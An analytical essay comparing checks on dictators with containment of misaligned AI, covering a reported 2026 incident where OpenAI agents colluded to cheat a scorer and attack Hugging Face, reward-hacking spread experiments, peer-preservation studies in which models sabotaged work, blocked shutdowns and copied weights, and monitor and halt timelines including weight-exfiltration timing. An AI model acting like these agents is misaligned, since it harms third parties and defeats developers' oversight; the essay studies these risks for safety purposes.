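Rivals can weaken a leader even if they never remove him, because he has to guard against them. In 1978 Idi Amin of Uganda faced a revolt by some of his own regiments and sent troops into Tanzania to pursue the survivors. He lost power in the war that followed. Hitler dealt with rivals more successfully. His men killed Strasser and Ernst Röhm, the commander of the stormtroopers, in the purge of 1934. But in 1944 Claus von Stauffenberg, an army officer whose post gave him access to Hitler's briefings, left a bomb beside him. Hitler survived, and the planned coup collapsed that night.

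Rivals are of limited help to those trying to restrain a dangerous leader, because they may remove him but keep everything else that made him dangerous. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also changed the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. After extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt, for example, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same ruling group.

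### Copies in place of subordinates

A leader needs other people to command his troops, run his police and collect his taxes. Anyone able to do these jobs for him could also do them for somebody else. He can choose subordinates too weak to threaten him, but they will probably serve him less well.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI that could replace these people would remove this limit on a dictator's power. The paper is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, such as a head of state with an army of robots that obey nobody else. It also covers the possibility that people stage a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal and later take power from them, which is closer to the German bargain of 1933.

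This argument applies to a misaligned AI system acting for itself only if its copies could do the subordinates' work. In December 2026, copies of a model could write software, analyse documents and send messages, but they could not guard a building or arrest a minister. Forethought assumes AI far more capable than that of 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Until such robots exist in large numbers, an AI system that needs force has to rely on people, who could turn on it as they turn on leaders.

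The argument also depends on the copies wanting the same thing, which identical weights do not guarantee. If each instance wants a high score on its own task, two instances that need the same computer are in conflict, just as identical twins would be if both wanted to be king. If each instead wants its model to stay in use, any instance can serve that aim, and none gains by betraying the others.

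Training could give AI agents separate aims or shared ones. Developers often reward an agent for completing its own task, which favours separate aims. They also increasingly train agents to work in teams, which may favour shared aims. Even agents with separate aims may cooperate when their interests coincide, as many of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant each agent to work alone. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that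 hosts AI models and data.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the test's target programs cannot be broken into by the permitted route. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its ExploitGym task was impossible posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

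The agents were trying to trick the program that scored their work. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they concluded that the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that did not exist. Many had read the same research paper and drawn the same mistaken conclusion from it, so having more of them did not correct the error. A system made of copies may have fewer traitors than a human government, but its members may also be less likely to notice when a plan makes no sense.

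The agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours quickly joined in. Early on 12 July most of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

Shared interest explains most of this cooperation. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each could have several motives. They classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 as mentioning help for their peers or the group. Soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages cooperate for similar reasons, and their alliance may end when one of them is paid.

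But some agents did more than self-interest required. They ran experiments on themselves that could ruin their chance of success, and several crashed or ended their own runs while providing information to others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers that had little computing budget left. One recruiter urged a reluctant agent to take part, arguing that it had already spoiled its score and so would lose nothing, while the result could "save hundreds", and the agent appears to have agreed.

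Most of these sacrifices were small, because the volunteers were nearly finished or expected to fail anyway. One agent agreed to end its run with a very large budget left, but it too believed its score was already spoiled. Another agent was still weighing its own success against the group's. It had planned an experiment for the group but cancelled it minutes before submitting its work, because the risk to its own task was too high.

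A hierarchy also formed, though nobody designed it. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. The new agent became an important coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR noticed no agents that benefited from the others' work without contributing. But agents did come into conflict. They overwrote shared files, ignored requests to wait, and once impersonated another agent by accident. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. These were failures of coordination more than struggles over leadership, and a human conspirator would have had little chance to exploit them by offering an agent a better job.

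### Agents that refused and agents that reported

A few agents refused to take part in some or all of the attack. One recognised it as malicious and stayed out of it. Another continued the attack but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan when another agent asked whether it should email a researcher from a hijacked account, and that agent obeyed. The third agent had itself found the login details that made the attack possible, so its veto did not mean it opposed the attack as a whole.

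No agent reported concerns to a human. METR searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some treated reporting as outside their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

In a human conspiracy, every additional member is another person who might talk. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 400 chance of alerting a human, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been only about 5 per cent (0.9975¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So either each agent's chance was probably lower than that, or the agents' choices were not independent. Either possibility weakens restrainers' hope that a large number of instances will produce an informer.

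The agents' failure to report is less alarming for two reasons. Some agents could not see any way to report, and developers could easily give them one. The agents on the board were also not a random sample. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* explains that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Messages from other agents may then have helped them justify what they were doing. The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched, and nobody knows how many of the rest would have joined or reported the board if they had found it.

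The inquiry had other limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had agreed with OpenAI to answer only seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, and the investigators could not question it. The investigation did not cover similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, or a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators did not examine how much this training contributed to the agents' cooperation, so it is unclear from the incident whether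 copies would cooperate as readily without it.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of seeing others misbehave from the effect of an agent's own tendency to look for ways to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests used to check its code was faulty, so correct code would fail. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

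| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat, then a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, then the same warning | 82% |

These rates come from several experiments with somewhat different setups, so small gaps between rows mean little. The large gaps show that agents with the same weights and the same rule against cheating can behave very differently depending on what they have seen. Copies do not automatically act as one, but once one of them breaks a rule and appears to get away with it, the others may quickly start acting alike.

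Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

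An honest instance of an AI system can partly fill the role of a disloyal subordinate by telling the other instances what is wrong before the misconduct looks normal. These warnings work much less well once an automatic check has accepted a cheat. People trying to contain the system may lose this protection without noticing if they let a faulty check approve bad work.

The habit was also easier to break than one might expect from the 94 per cent figure. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. When a new instance took over with only the earlier agent's written notes, the gap narrowed to 39 against 32 per cent. Restarting the instances and clearing their shared records might therefore stop an outbreak. No one can do the same to a leader's followers, who remember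 what they have seen. In July 2026, however, the agents' discoveries remained available on the message board after individual runs had ended.

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested copied the cheats, as did two open models, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This is the clearest evidence that training can produce an agent that does not follow its peers. It does not mean that Anthropic's models reliably behave this way, since Vaid cites other work in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The experiments were also narrow, because every task involved programming with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

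### Whether models protect one another

Reporting a dangerous model could get that model shut down, whereas reporting a faulty test harms no other model. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave models tasks that would harm another model. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one scenario in which a fictional company told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, even though this would shut down another AI agent.

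*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all the models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, acted to protect another model at least some of the time, though nobody had asked them to. They introduced errors into their work, changed settings to block a shutdown, pretended to share their users' aims, and copied another model's weights elsewhere.

Fortune (2026) reports several possible explanations from the researchers for why the models protected other models. They may have been imitating how people protect one another, they may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or there may be "something resembling AI solidarity". The explanation matters because a model with a general aversion to harm might also protect people from a dangerous AI system, while a model that sided with other AI systems would be useless as an informer. The experiments show that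 models from several companies protect other models, but they used staged situations, which models increasingly recognise, and they do not show how a model would choose between protecting another model and protecting people.

### Rivals from other companies

People trying to restrain an AI system can bring in a rival from outside, which Schleicher could not do. They can use a competing company's model to watch the system, and that company has a commercial reason to expose flaws in its competitor's product. Forethought similarly recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, so that the whole force does not share a single set of loyalties.

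Such rivals would be more useful if they missed different things. Suppose one monitor has a 60 per cent chance of catching a dangerous act. Three monitors that fail independently have a 94 per cent chance of catching it between them (1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94), but three copies that always miss the same acts still have only a 60 per cent chance. Models from different companies probably fall in between, because they learn from much of the same public text and their developers use similar methods.

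The Hugging Face inquiry shows the danger of relying on a closely related model to review an AI system's actions. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were examining. In one case, an attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the first reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the act. METR found no case of a reviewer lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

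A competing model might also bargain with its rival instead of exposing it, if it had more to gain that way. Two misaligned systems from different companies could have different goals and still both prefer less human control. Political rivals make such pacts too. In 1933, Hitler and the conservatives disagreed about a great deal but agreed on getting rid of parliamentary government. A pact is harder to make if the systems come from separate developers and cannot communicate privately, but the July incident shows how difficult it can be to prevent private communication even within one company.

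If a rival system exposes the first, the people trying to contain AI systems may then rely on the rival more heavily, as a country might come to depend on the general who overthrew its dictator. An informer is safer if it gains nothing from the other system's removal. This is easier to arrange with an AI monitor than with a politician, because developers can limit the monitor's access to what it needs to read records and raise an alarm.

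### A successor as a rival

A developer's next model is a potential rival to its current one. The new model takes over the current model's work and computers, and if its aims are different, it has no reason to keep the older model's secrets. Developers could use it to search old records for misconduct that earlier monitors missed, much as a politician's successor often opens the previous administration's files.

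But a model's successor may have inherited its aims. AI companies increasingly use existing models to write code and prepare data for new ones, so a misaligned model might be able to influence what its replacement learns. Forethought describes how a company's chief executive could order one generation of AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next, which would then pass it on. A misaligned model could try this without an order, though it would have to avoid detection by the people and other models checking the work. A developer that wants the new model to check the old one therefore has reason to keep the old one out of the new one's training.

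## Whether people can act in time against a fast AI system

Restrainers who have noticed a danger and have the power to end it can still act too late. They are in time only if

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until the harm cannot be undone

where each side counts from the start of the dangerous action. A warning before that start gives them extra time. A faster opponent shortens the time on the right and leaves the restrainers as slow as they were.

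It is often hard to say when harm becomes permanent. Nobody can take back a secret once a hacker has published it, but when a government fills the courts with its supporters over years, each new judge makes the damage harder to reverse.

### How fast AI systems work

An instance of a language model generating 100 tokens per second would write about 4,500 words a minute, at about three words for every four tokens. That is 18 times a typical human reading speed of 250 words a minute. Most instances are slower. According to Epoch AI's figures, users of leading models typically receive 30 to 60 tokens per second, or 1,350 to 2,700 words a minute, which is 5 to 11 times reading speed.

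The gap in writing speed is wider. The elite debaters in the persuasion trials wrote about 36 words a minute, so a typical AI instance writes roughly 40 to 75 times as fast.

An agent's writing speed exaggerates how quickly it gets things done, because the agent also has to wait for programs to run and for other people's computers to respond. METR found that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, which is a better guide. Later systems may be much faster. AI 2027 forecasts copies of an AI system that think 50 times as fast as a person.

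The total output of all the instances matters more to supervisors than the speed of any one instance. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days in July 2026. If these averaged 100 words, one person would need about 470 hours to read them all.

### Vinge's argument that confinement fails

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the classic argument about speed in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with limited contact with the outside, by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Vinge argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoner would almost certainly come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He concluded that confining a mind that fast was impractical.

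Whether people can act in time depends heavily on how much faster the AI thinks. If it thinks a million times faster than the people containing it, one hour for them is 114 years for the AI. If it thinks ten times faster, an hour is one long working day. Current AI systems are much closer to the second case. A thousand instances can do more thinking in that hour, but they work in parallel, and some problems need one long chain of thought.

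Unlike Vinge's prisoner, who keeps thinking while the masters sleep, an AI instance computes only when its hardware is running. Its operators can stop it after each answer and study the answer for a month without giving it more time to think. They lose this protection when they leave agents running unattended for days, though agents are most useful when run this way.

Vinge doubted that speed was enough, suggesting that a dog's mind running very fast might never reach a human insight. A contained AI system, however fast, can also learn about its operators only as quickly as they reveal information. Speed therefore adds most to the danger when the system already plans well and has plenty of information.

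### Fifty-two days in 1933

The Enabling Act passed 52 days after Hitler became chancellor. Nobody had to spend any of that time uncovering his plan, because Papen already knew it, and stopping him would have required little more than Hindenburg's signature.

Extra time helps people restrain an opponent only if they would eventually act. Hindenburg never decided to act against Hitler, even in the months after the Enabling Act, so a slower opponent would not have saved the conservatives.

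### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a fault in trading software cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives a detailed account of the morning in its action against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. Knight had also moved the part of the program that signaled to the old function when an order was complete, and had never retested the function. When customers' orders arrived, the eighth server therefore kept buying and selling, producing more than 4 million trades from 212 customer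 orders.

The first warnings came well before the market opened at 9:30 and the harm began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the faulty function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, senior staff at Knight could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. The firm had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and orders kept going out while its technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made things worse by setting off the old function there too.

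Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. It spent most of that time diagnosing the problem, although it could have disconnected the system without a diagnosis. The firm knew how to build an automatic shutdown, since it already had them for some strategies of one trading group, but it had not put one on this system.

This was an ordinary malfunction, and the software did not resist attempts to stop it. A misaligned AI system might, and it might also mislead staff about the cause. But Knight's staff had trouble even without being misled, because they had not decided in advance what would make them shut the system down.

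### OpenAI's halt procedures

OpenAI was even slower in 2026. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) reports that weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, Stimson (2026) reports that OpenAI took a week after the attack to realise that its own agent was responsible.

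In August, OpenAI set time limits on both detecting problems and making decisions about them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to slower, more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring detecting something worrying.

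For the most serious alerts, safety, security and research staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this pause as immediate, but a person still has to order it. A newer system halts model output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

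The limits total just over an hour, and stopping accounts for about 1 per cent of that. But they are targets, and the first half-hour starts only when the monitoring detects something, so a model that got past the detectors would have much longer to act.

The most valuable part of OpenAI's procedure may be its rule that staff uncertainty is a reason to pause. At Knight, and in Germany in 1933, the dangerous actor stayed in place because people were unsure.

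On 20 September an internal research model got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

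| Case | Detection | Decision | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | Before Hitler took office | Never | One signature |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | First warnings 89 minutes before trading opened | Most of 45 minutes, spent on diagnosis | Within the same 45 minutes |
| OpenAI's targets | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 seconds |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | Up to 15 minutes | 3 minutes to acknowledge the alert | About 2.5 hours |

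Detecting a problem and deciding how to respond usually take most of the time, but in the September run about nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had seen the alert. A stop button that nobody has tested under realistic conditions may not work, and someone has to check that the run has ended. OpenAI has designed Control Room to halt model output if Control Room itself breaks down.

Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. Programs it started on other computers may keep running, and the malicious package Claude Mythos 5 published would have stayed online after the model stopped.

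### What a fast system could do in an hour

At typical speeds, one instance of an AI system can write 81,000 to 162,000 words in an hour, about as much as one or two novels. Whether an hour is too long for people trying to restrain the system depends on what it is trying to do.

Copying a model's weights to an outside computer is probably the most important digital action that people could not reverse. Copying the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6's weights would take about 67 minutes over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, slightly longer than OpenAI's targets allow for stopping a run. Over a connection ten times as fast, the copy would take less than seven minutes and finish before most alerts went out.

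People can also gain time by slowing the system's actions. If the developer limited the outgoing connection to 100 megabits per second, the same copy would take about 11 hours. Banks do something similar when they hold a large transfer until someone has checked it. Setting such limits is often easier than getting people to decide faster, and the limits work even if nobody suspects the system yet.

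Away from computers, fast thinking saves much less time. Suppose that thinking takes up a share f of the time a plan needs, and that a system thinks k times as fast as a person. The whole plan then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If thinking takes up half the time people need to carry out a plan, a system that thinks 50 times as fast would carry it out only about twice as fast. If thinking takes up 99 per cent of the time, as it might in breaking into a computer network, the system would be about 34 times as fast.

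Hitler became chancellor 52 days before the Enabling Act was passed in 1933, and 34 of those days passed before the election of 5 March. Faster thinking would hardly have shortened that wait, because officials had to organise the vote and parties had to campaign. Building a data centre also takes months or years, and winning an army's loyalty takes longer. If an AI system needs an election, a data centre or an army, the people trying to restrain it have time to meet, argue and change their minds.

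Speed can still matter within a slow plan. The decree suspending civil liberties came a day after the Reichstag fire, before anyone could have investigated the fire properly. An AI system could have a plausible proposal ready within minutes of a crisis, while the people who might object were still finding out what had happened. Officials can protect themselves by refusing to adopt emergency measures on the day they are proposed, though some emergencies require action that day.

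### Automated monitors and false alarms

Vinge compared a fast prisoner with slow masters, but the people restraining an AI can use fast machines too. OpenAI's detectors keep up with the model because they run on every token. The company estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

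Monitoring helps only where it is turned on. Before the July attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools.

Some monitors can also stop a model without waiting for a person. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built for long tasks, that behaved in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and, before restoring limited access, added a monitor that follows everything the model does in a session and can pause the session by itself. The user then reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The time a person takes to decide therefore does not delay the pause.

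Automatic pauses work well only if false alarms are rare or quick to resolve. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents a day, a monitor wrongly flags one in every thousand, and a dangerous run happens once in 100 days. Staff would then see ten false alarms a day, or about a thousand for every real one. At half an hour each, these would take up five hours of staff time a day. The greater danger is that staff will stop taking alerts seriously, as Knight's employees ignored e-mails that rarely seemed to matter.

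It can still be right to pause every time. Pausing makes sense if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the harm that a pause would prevent, and C is the cost of pausing. With one real alarm in a thousand and a cost of $1,000 to pause a single run, it is worth pausing to prevent any harm above about $1 million. Knight lost that much every six seconds. If the only available response is a shutdown of the whole company that costs $100 million, the harm would have to exceed $100 billion. Restrainers who can stop one run at a time will therefore find it much easier to act on weak evidence.

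A fast monitor can also make the same mistake every time. When Anthropic tested a monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, for example, the monitor accepted the model's own mistaken reasoning. Fortune notes other research in which a model's written reasoning did not accurately reflect its motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely. Detectors that read a model's internal activity provide a partly separate check.

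### Pausing a system that people want to use

OpenAI stopped valuable work twice in 2026 because of safety concerns. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold for longer. After the September escape, it suspended training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped.

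These pauses are good evidence that a company can bring itself to stop. OpenAI's managers showed more resolve than Papen did by going ahead with new security requirements despite what the company said were "great cost and delays" to its research.

They also acted after public embarrassment. The warning signs Sabin describes did not lead to a comparable halt before the July attack, when pausing would have done the most good. A company that pauses alone may also lose ground to its competitors. The Next Web reported that while OpenAI was slowing down in August, Anthropic said it did not need to. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but a manager who must decide within 30 minutes will know that rivals are still working.

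Training is also easier to pause than a service that people depend on. A delayed training run frustrates researchers, but customers who lost a model they used every day would demand it back. Developers could make a service easier to halt by rehearsing the halt with their customers and keeping an older, less capable model ready to take over the most urgent work.

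## Ageing, death and replacement

People trying to contain a leader may outlive him even if they cannot remove him. In the 2018 documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, the entrepreneur Elon Musk said that an evil human dictator will at least die one day, but "for an AI there would be no death" (quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*). Musk also warned that whoever developed a "godlike" superintelligence could take over the world (Ducharme, 2018, *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*). Not dying would help an AI system keep power but would do little to help it gain power.

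80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* discusses permanent rule, mainly by human dictators who use AI. Even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely lasted more than a few decades. Some were brought down by resistance at home and others by war, and some changed after the dictator died because nobody could guarantee that the next ruler would carry on as before. AI might help a dictator overcome all of these threats. The author put the chance of such a regime lasting indefinitely at much less than 1 per cent, while others have put it as high as 5 per cent.

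Musk's remark concerns only the dictator's death, so its force depends on how much usually changes when a dictator dies.

### What follows a dictator's natural death

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 autocratic leaders who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They compared what followed these deaths with what followed when autocrats left power in other ways, such as coups, revolts and term limits. A regime here means the group in power and its rules for governing, so it can outlast any one leader. They also give the main results in *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, published by Good Authority.

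| Outcome | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in place the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in place five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the same year | 6% | 32% |
| Share of fallen regimes that gave way to democracy | 30% | 46% |

About 4 per cent of natural deaths, or about three of the 79, led to democracy by the following year, compared with about 26 per cent of other exits. The 4 per cent comes from multiplying the first and last rows (0.13 × 0.30 ≈ 0.04).

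The two groups of leaders differed before they left office, so these numbers do not show that a dictator's death has almost no effect. Those who died in office had ruled for an average of 16 years, and the others for seven. The first group lasted that long because the people around them preferred supporting them to challenging them, and those people still had good reason to stick together after the leader died. Coups and revolts happen where the elite or the public has already turned against the leader.

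Ageing can also bring a leader down before he dies. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz thought Zimbabwe would be at elevated risk of instability if Robert Mugabe, then 92, died in office. The army removed him a year later, during a fight over who would succeed him. His age had a lot to do with his fall, but a study of natural deaths would not count it and so misses part of mortality's effect on dictators.

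A regime can also survive its leader's death but become much less harsh. The Communist Party still ruled the Soviet Union after Joseph Stalin died in March 1953, but within a month his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. For people living under a dictator, such a change may matter more than whether the same party stays in power.

### Comparing assassinations that succeeded with those that failed

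*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) studies the effect of a leader's death using 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. Because whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on chance, comparing successful and failed attempts approximates a randomised experiment.

Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Comparing countries with and without attempts would be misleading, since assassins are more likely to strike where there is already trouble. NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* explains that they assumed chance largely decides whether the leader dies once an attacker has fired the gun or set off the bomb. When they checked, survival was mostly unrelated to the country's situation or to features of the attack other than the weapon, so the failed attempts can serve as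 a control group.

A small accident can decide whether an assassination attempt succeeds. In November 1939, a time bomb hidden by Georg Elser killed eight people in the Munich beer hall where the 1923 coup had begun. Hitler had left 13 minutes before the explosion because fog forced him to travel home by train instead of flying.

Jones and Olken found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an attempt to assassinate its autocrat if the attempt succeeded than if it failed, and that these moves lasted. But the comparison cannot separate the benefit of a success from the harm of a failure. If a failed attempt leads to repression, a successful one looks better by comparison. After the bomb of July 1944 failed to kill Hitler, for example, the regime arrested thousands of people.

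This result is compatible with the findings on natural deaths. An assassination is sudden and often strikes a leader whose position is contested, while a natural death tends to come late in a secure career and after some warning. Rumours that Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan was gravely ill circulated for weeks before he died in 2016, and power passed smoothly to his prime minister. Moving towards democracy also requires less change than replacing the regime. Together, the two studies suggest that one leader's death can change a country's course, but that a death from old age is unlikely to.

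### Months in 1933 and decades afterwards

It would have been an especially poor plan in Germany, because Hitler was 43 when he became chancellor and Hindenburg, who was supposed to restrain him, was 85. If a man of 43 has a 0.6 per cent chance of dying in a given year and a man of 85 has a 20 per cent chance, their chances of dying over the next 18 months are about 1 per cent and 28 per cent.

On 1 August 1934, with President Hindenburg close to death, Hitler's cabinet passed a law that would merge the president's office with the chancellor's once Hindenburg died. He died the next morning, which left nobody with the legal power to dismiss Hitler. The armed forces began swearing an oath to Hitler personally.

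An AI system that stayed in use for decades would similarly outlast every minister, director and engineer who first agreed on its limits. Their successors might not know why a safeguard existed, and might drop it to save money. No AI model has yet been in use long enough for this to happen, because developers replace models much faster than organisations replace their senior staff.

Leaders' deaths threaten a regime more over a century than over a decade, because each new leader will die too. Suppose that a regime's leaders all die in office, 16 years apart, and that it has a 76 per cent chance of surviving the five years after each death. Its chance of surviving five deaths, over about 80 years, is then 25 per cent (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25). This exaggerates the effect of death, since some regimes would have fallen in those years anyway. But it supports a modest version of Musk's claim: a ruler that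 never died would avoid a danger that human regimes face repeatedly, though it could still lose a war or face a revolt.

Faster technological progress could also make mortality a weaker restraint on human rulers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. It includes ways of locking in one set of values among the problems that could follow. At that pace, a ruler's 16 years in office would cover more than 160 years of change at the old rate, and a natural death would come too late to reverse most of it. Not dying of old age would then give an AI ruler less of an advantage over a human one.

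### How a developer ends an AI model

A model's weights do not age. A copy restored after fifty years will work exactly as it did on the first day, although its knowledge will be out of date and newer models will probably outperform it. Death stops a human leader from acting and makes his return impossible. A developer has to stop a model from acting and prevent its return separately, and most measures for doing so are easy to reverse.

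| Measure | What it ends | How the developer could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the instances | The work in progress | Start new instances |
| Withdrawing the model from service | Customers' use of it | Reopen access |
| Encrypting the weights and restricting access | Use by the developer's own staff | Decrypt the weights |
| Deleting every copy of the weights | The model itself | Train a new model, which would not be identical |

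OpenAI applied the first three measures, where they were relevant, to the research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The model was never meant for customers. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated the model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access to it. The announcement does not mention deleting the model.

OpenAI's technical report shows that shutting down the models took more than one command. On 20 July the company found evidence that its agents might have been behind the attack. By 23 July staff had reported stopping all work involving the whole family of related models and restricting access to the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the model and any models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another little-used checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) from the same family. OpenAI also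 moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

All of this happened inside one company, which controlled the computers and had not released the weights, yet finding the last known checkpoint took nine days. OpenAI also had little to lose by switching the model off, since only a few of its researchers used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents played a smaller part in the attack, remained available to customers, with safeguards that were absent from the tests.

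Removing a model may also leave behind things that its instances made, and restrainers need to remove both to keep an AI system from returning. Early in July, before the attack, OpenAI had rebuilt the internal software store that its agents were using as a message board, which happened to erase their messages. But the same model was still running, and by 8 July its agents had set up a new board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access.

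### Retirement on a schedule

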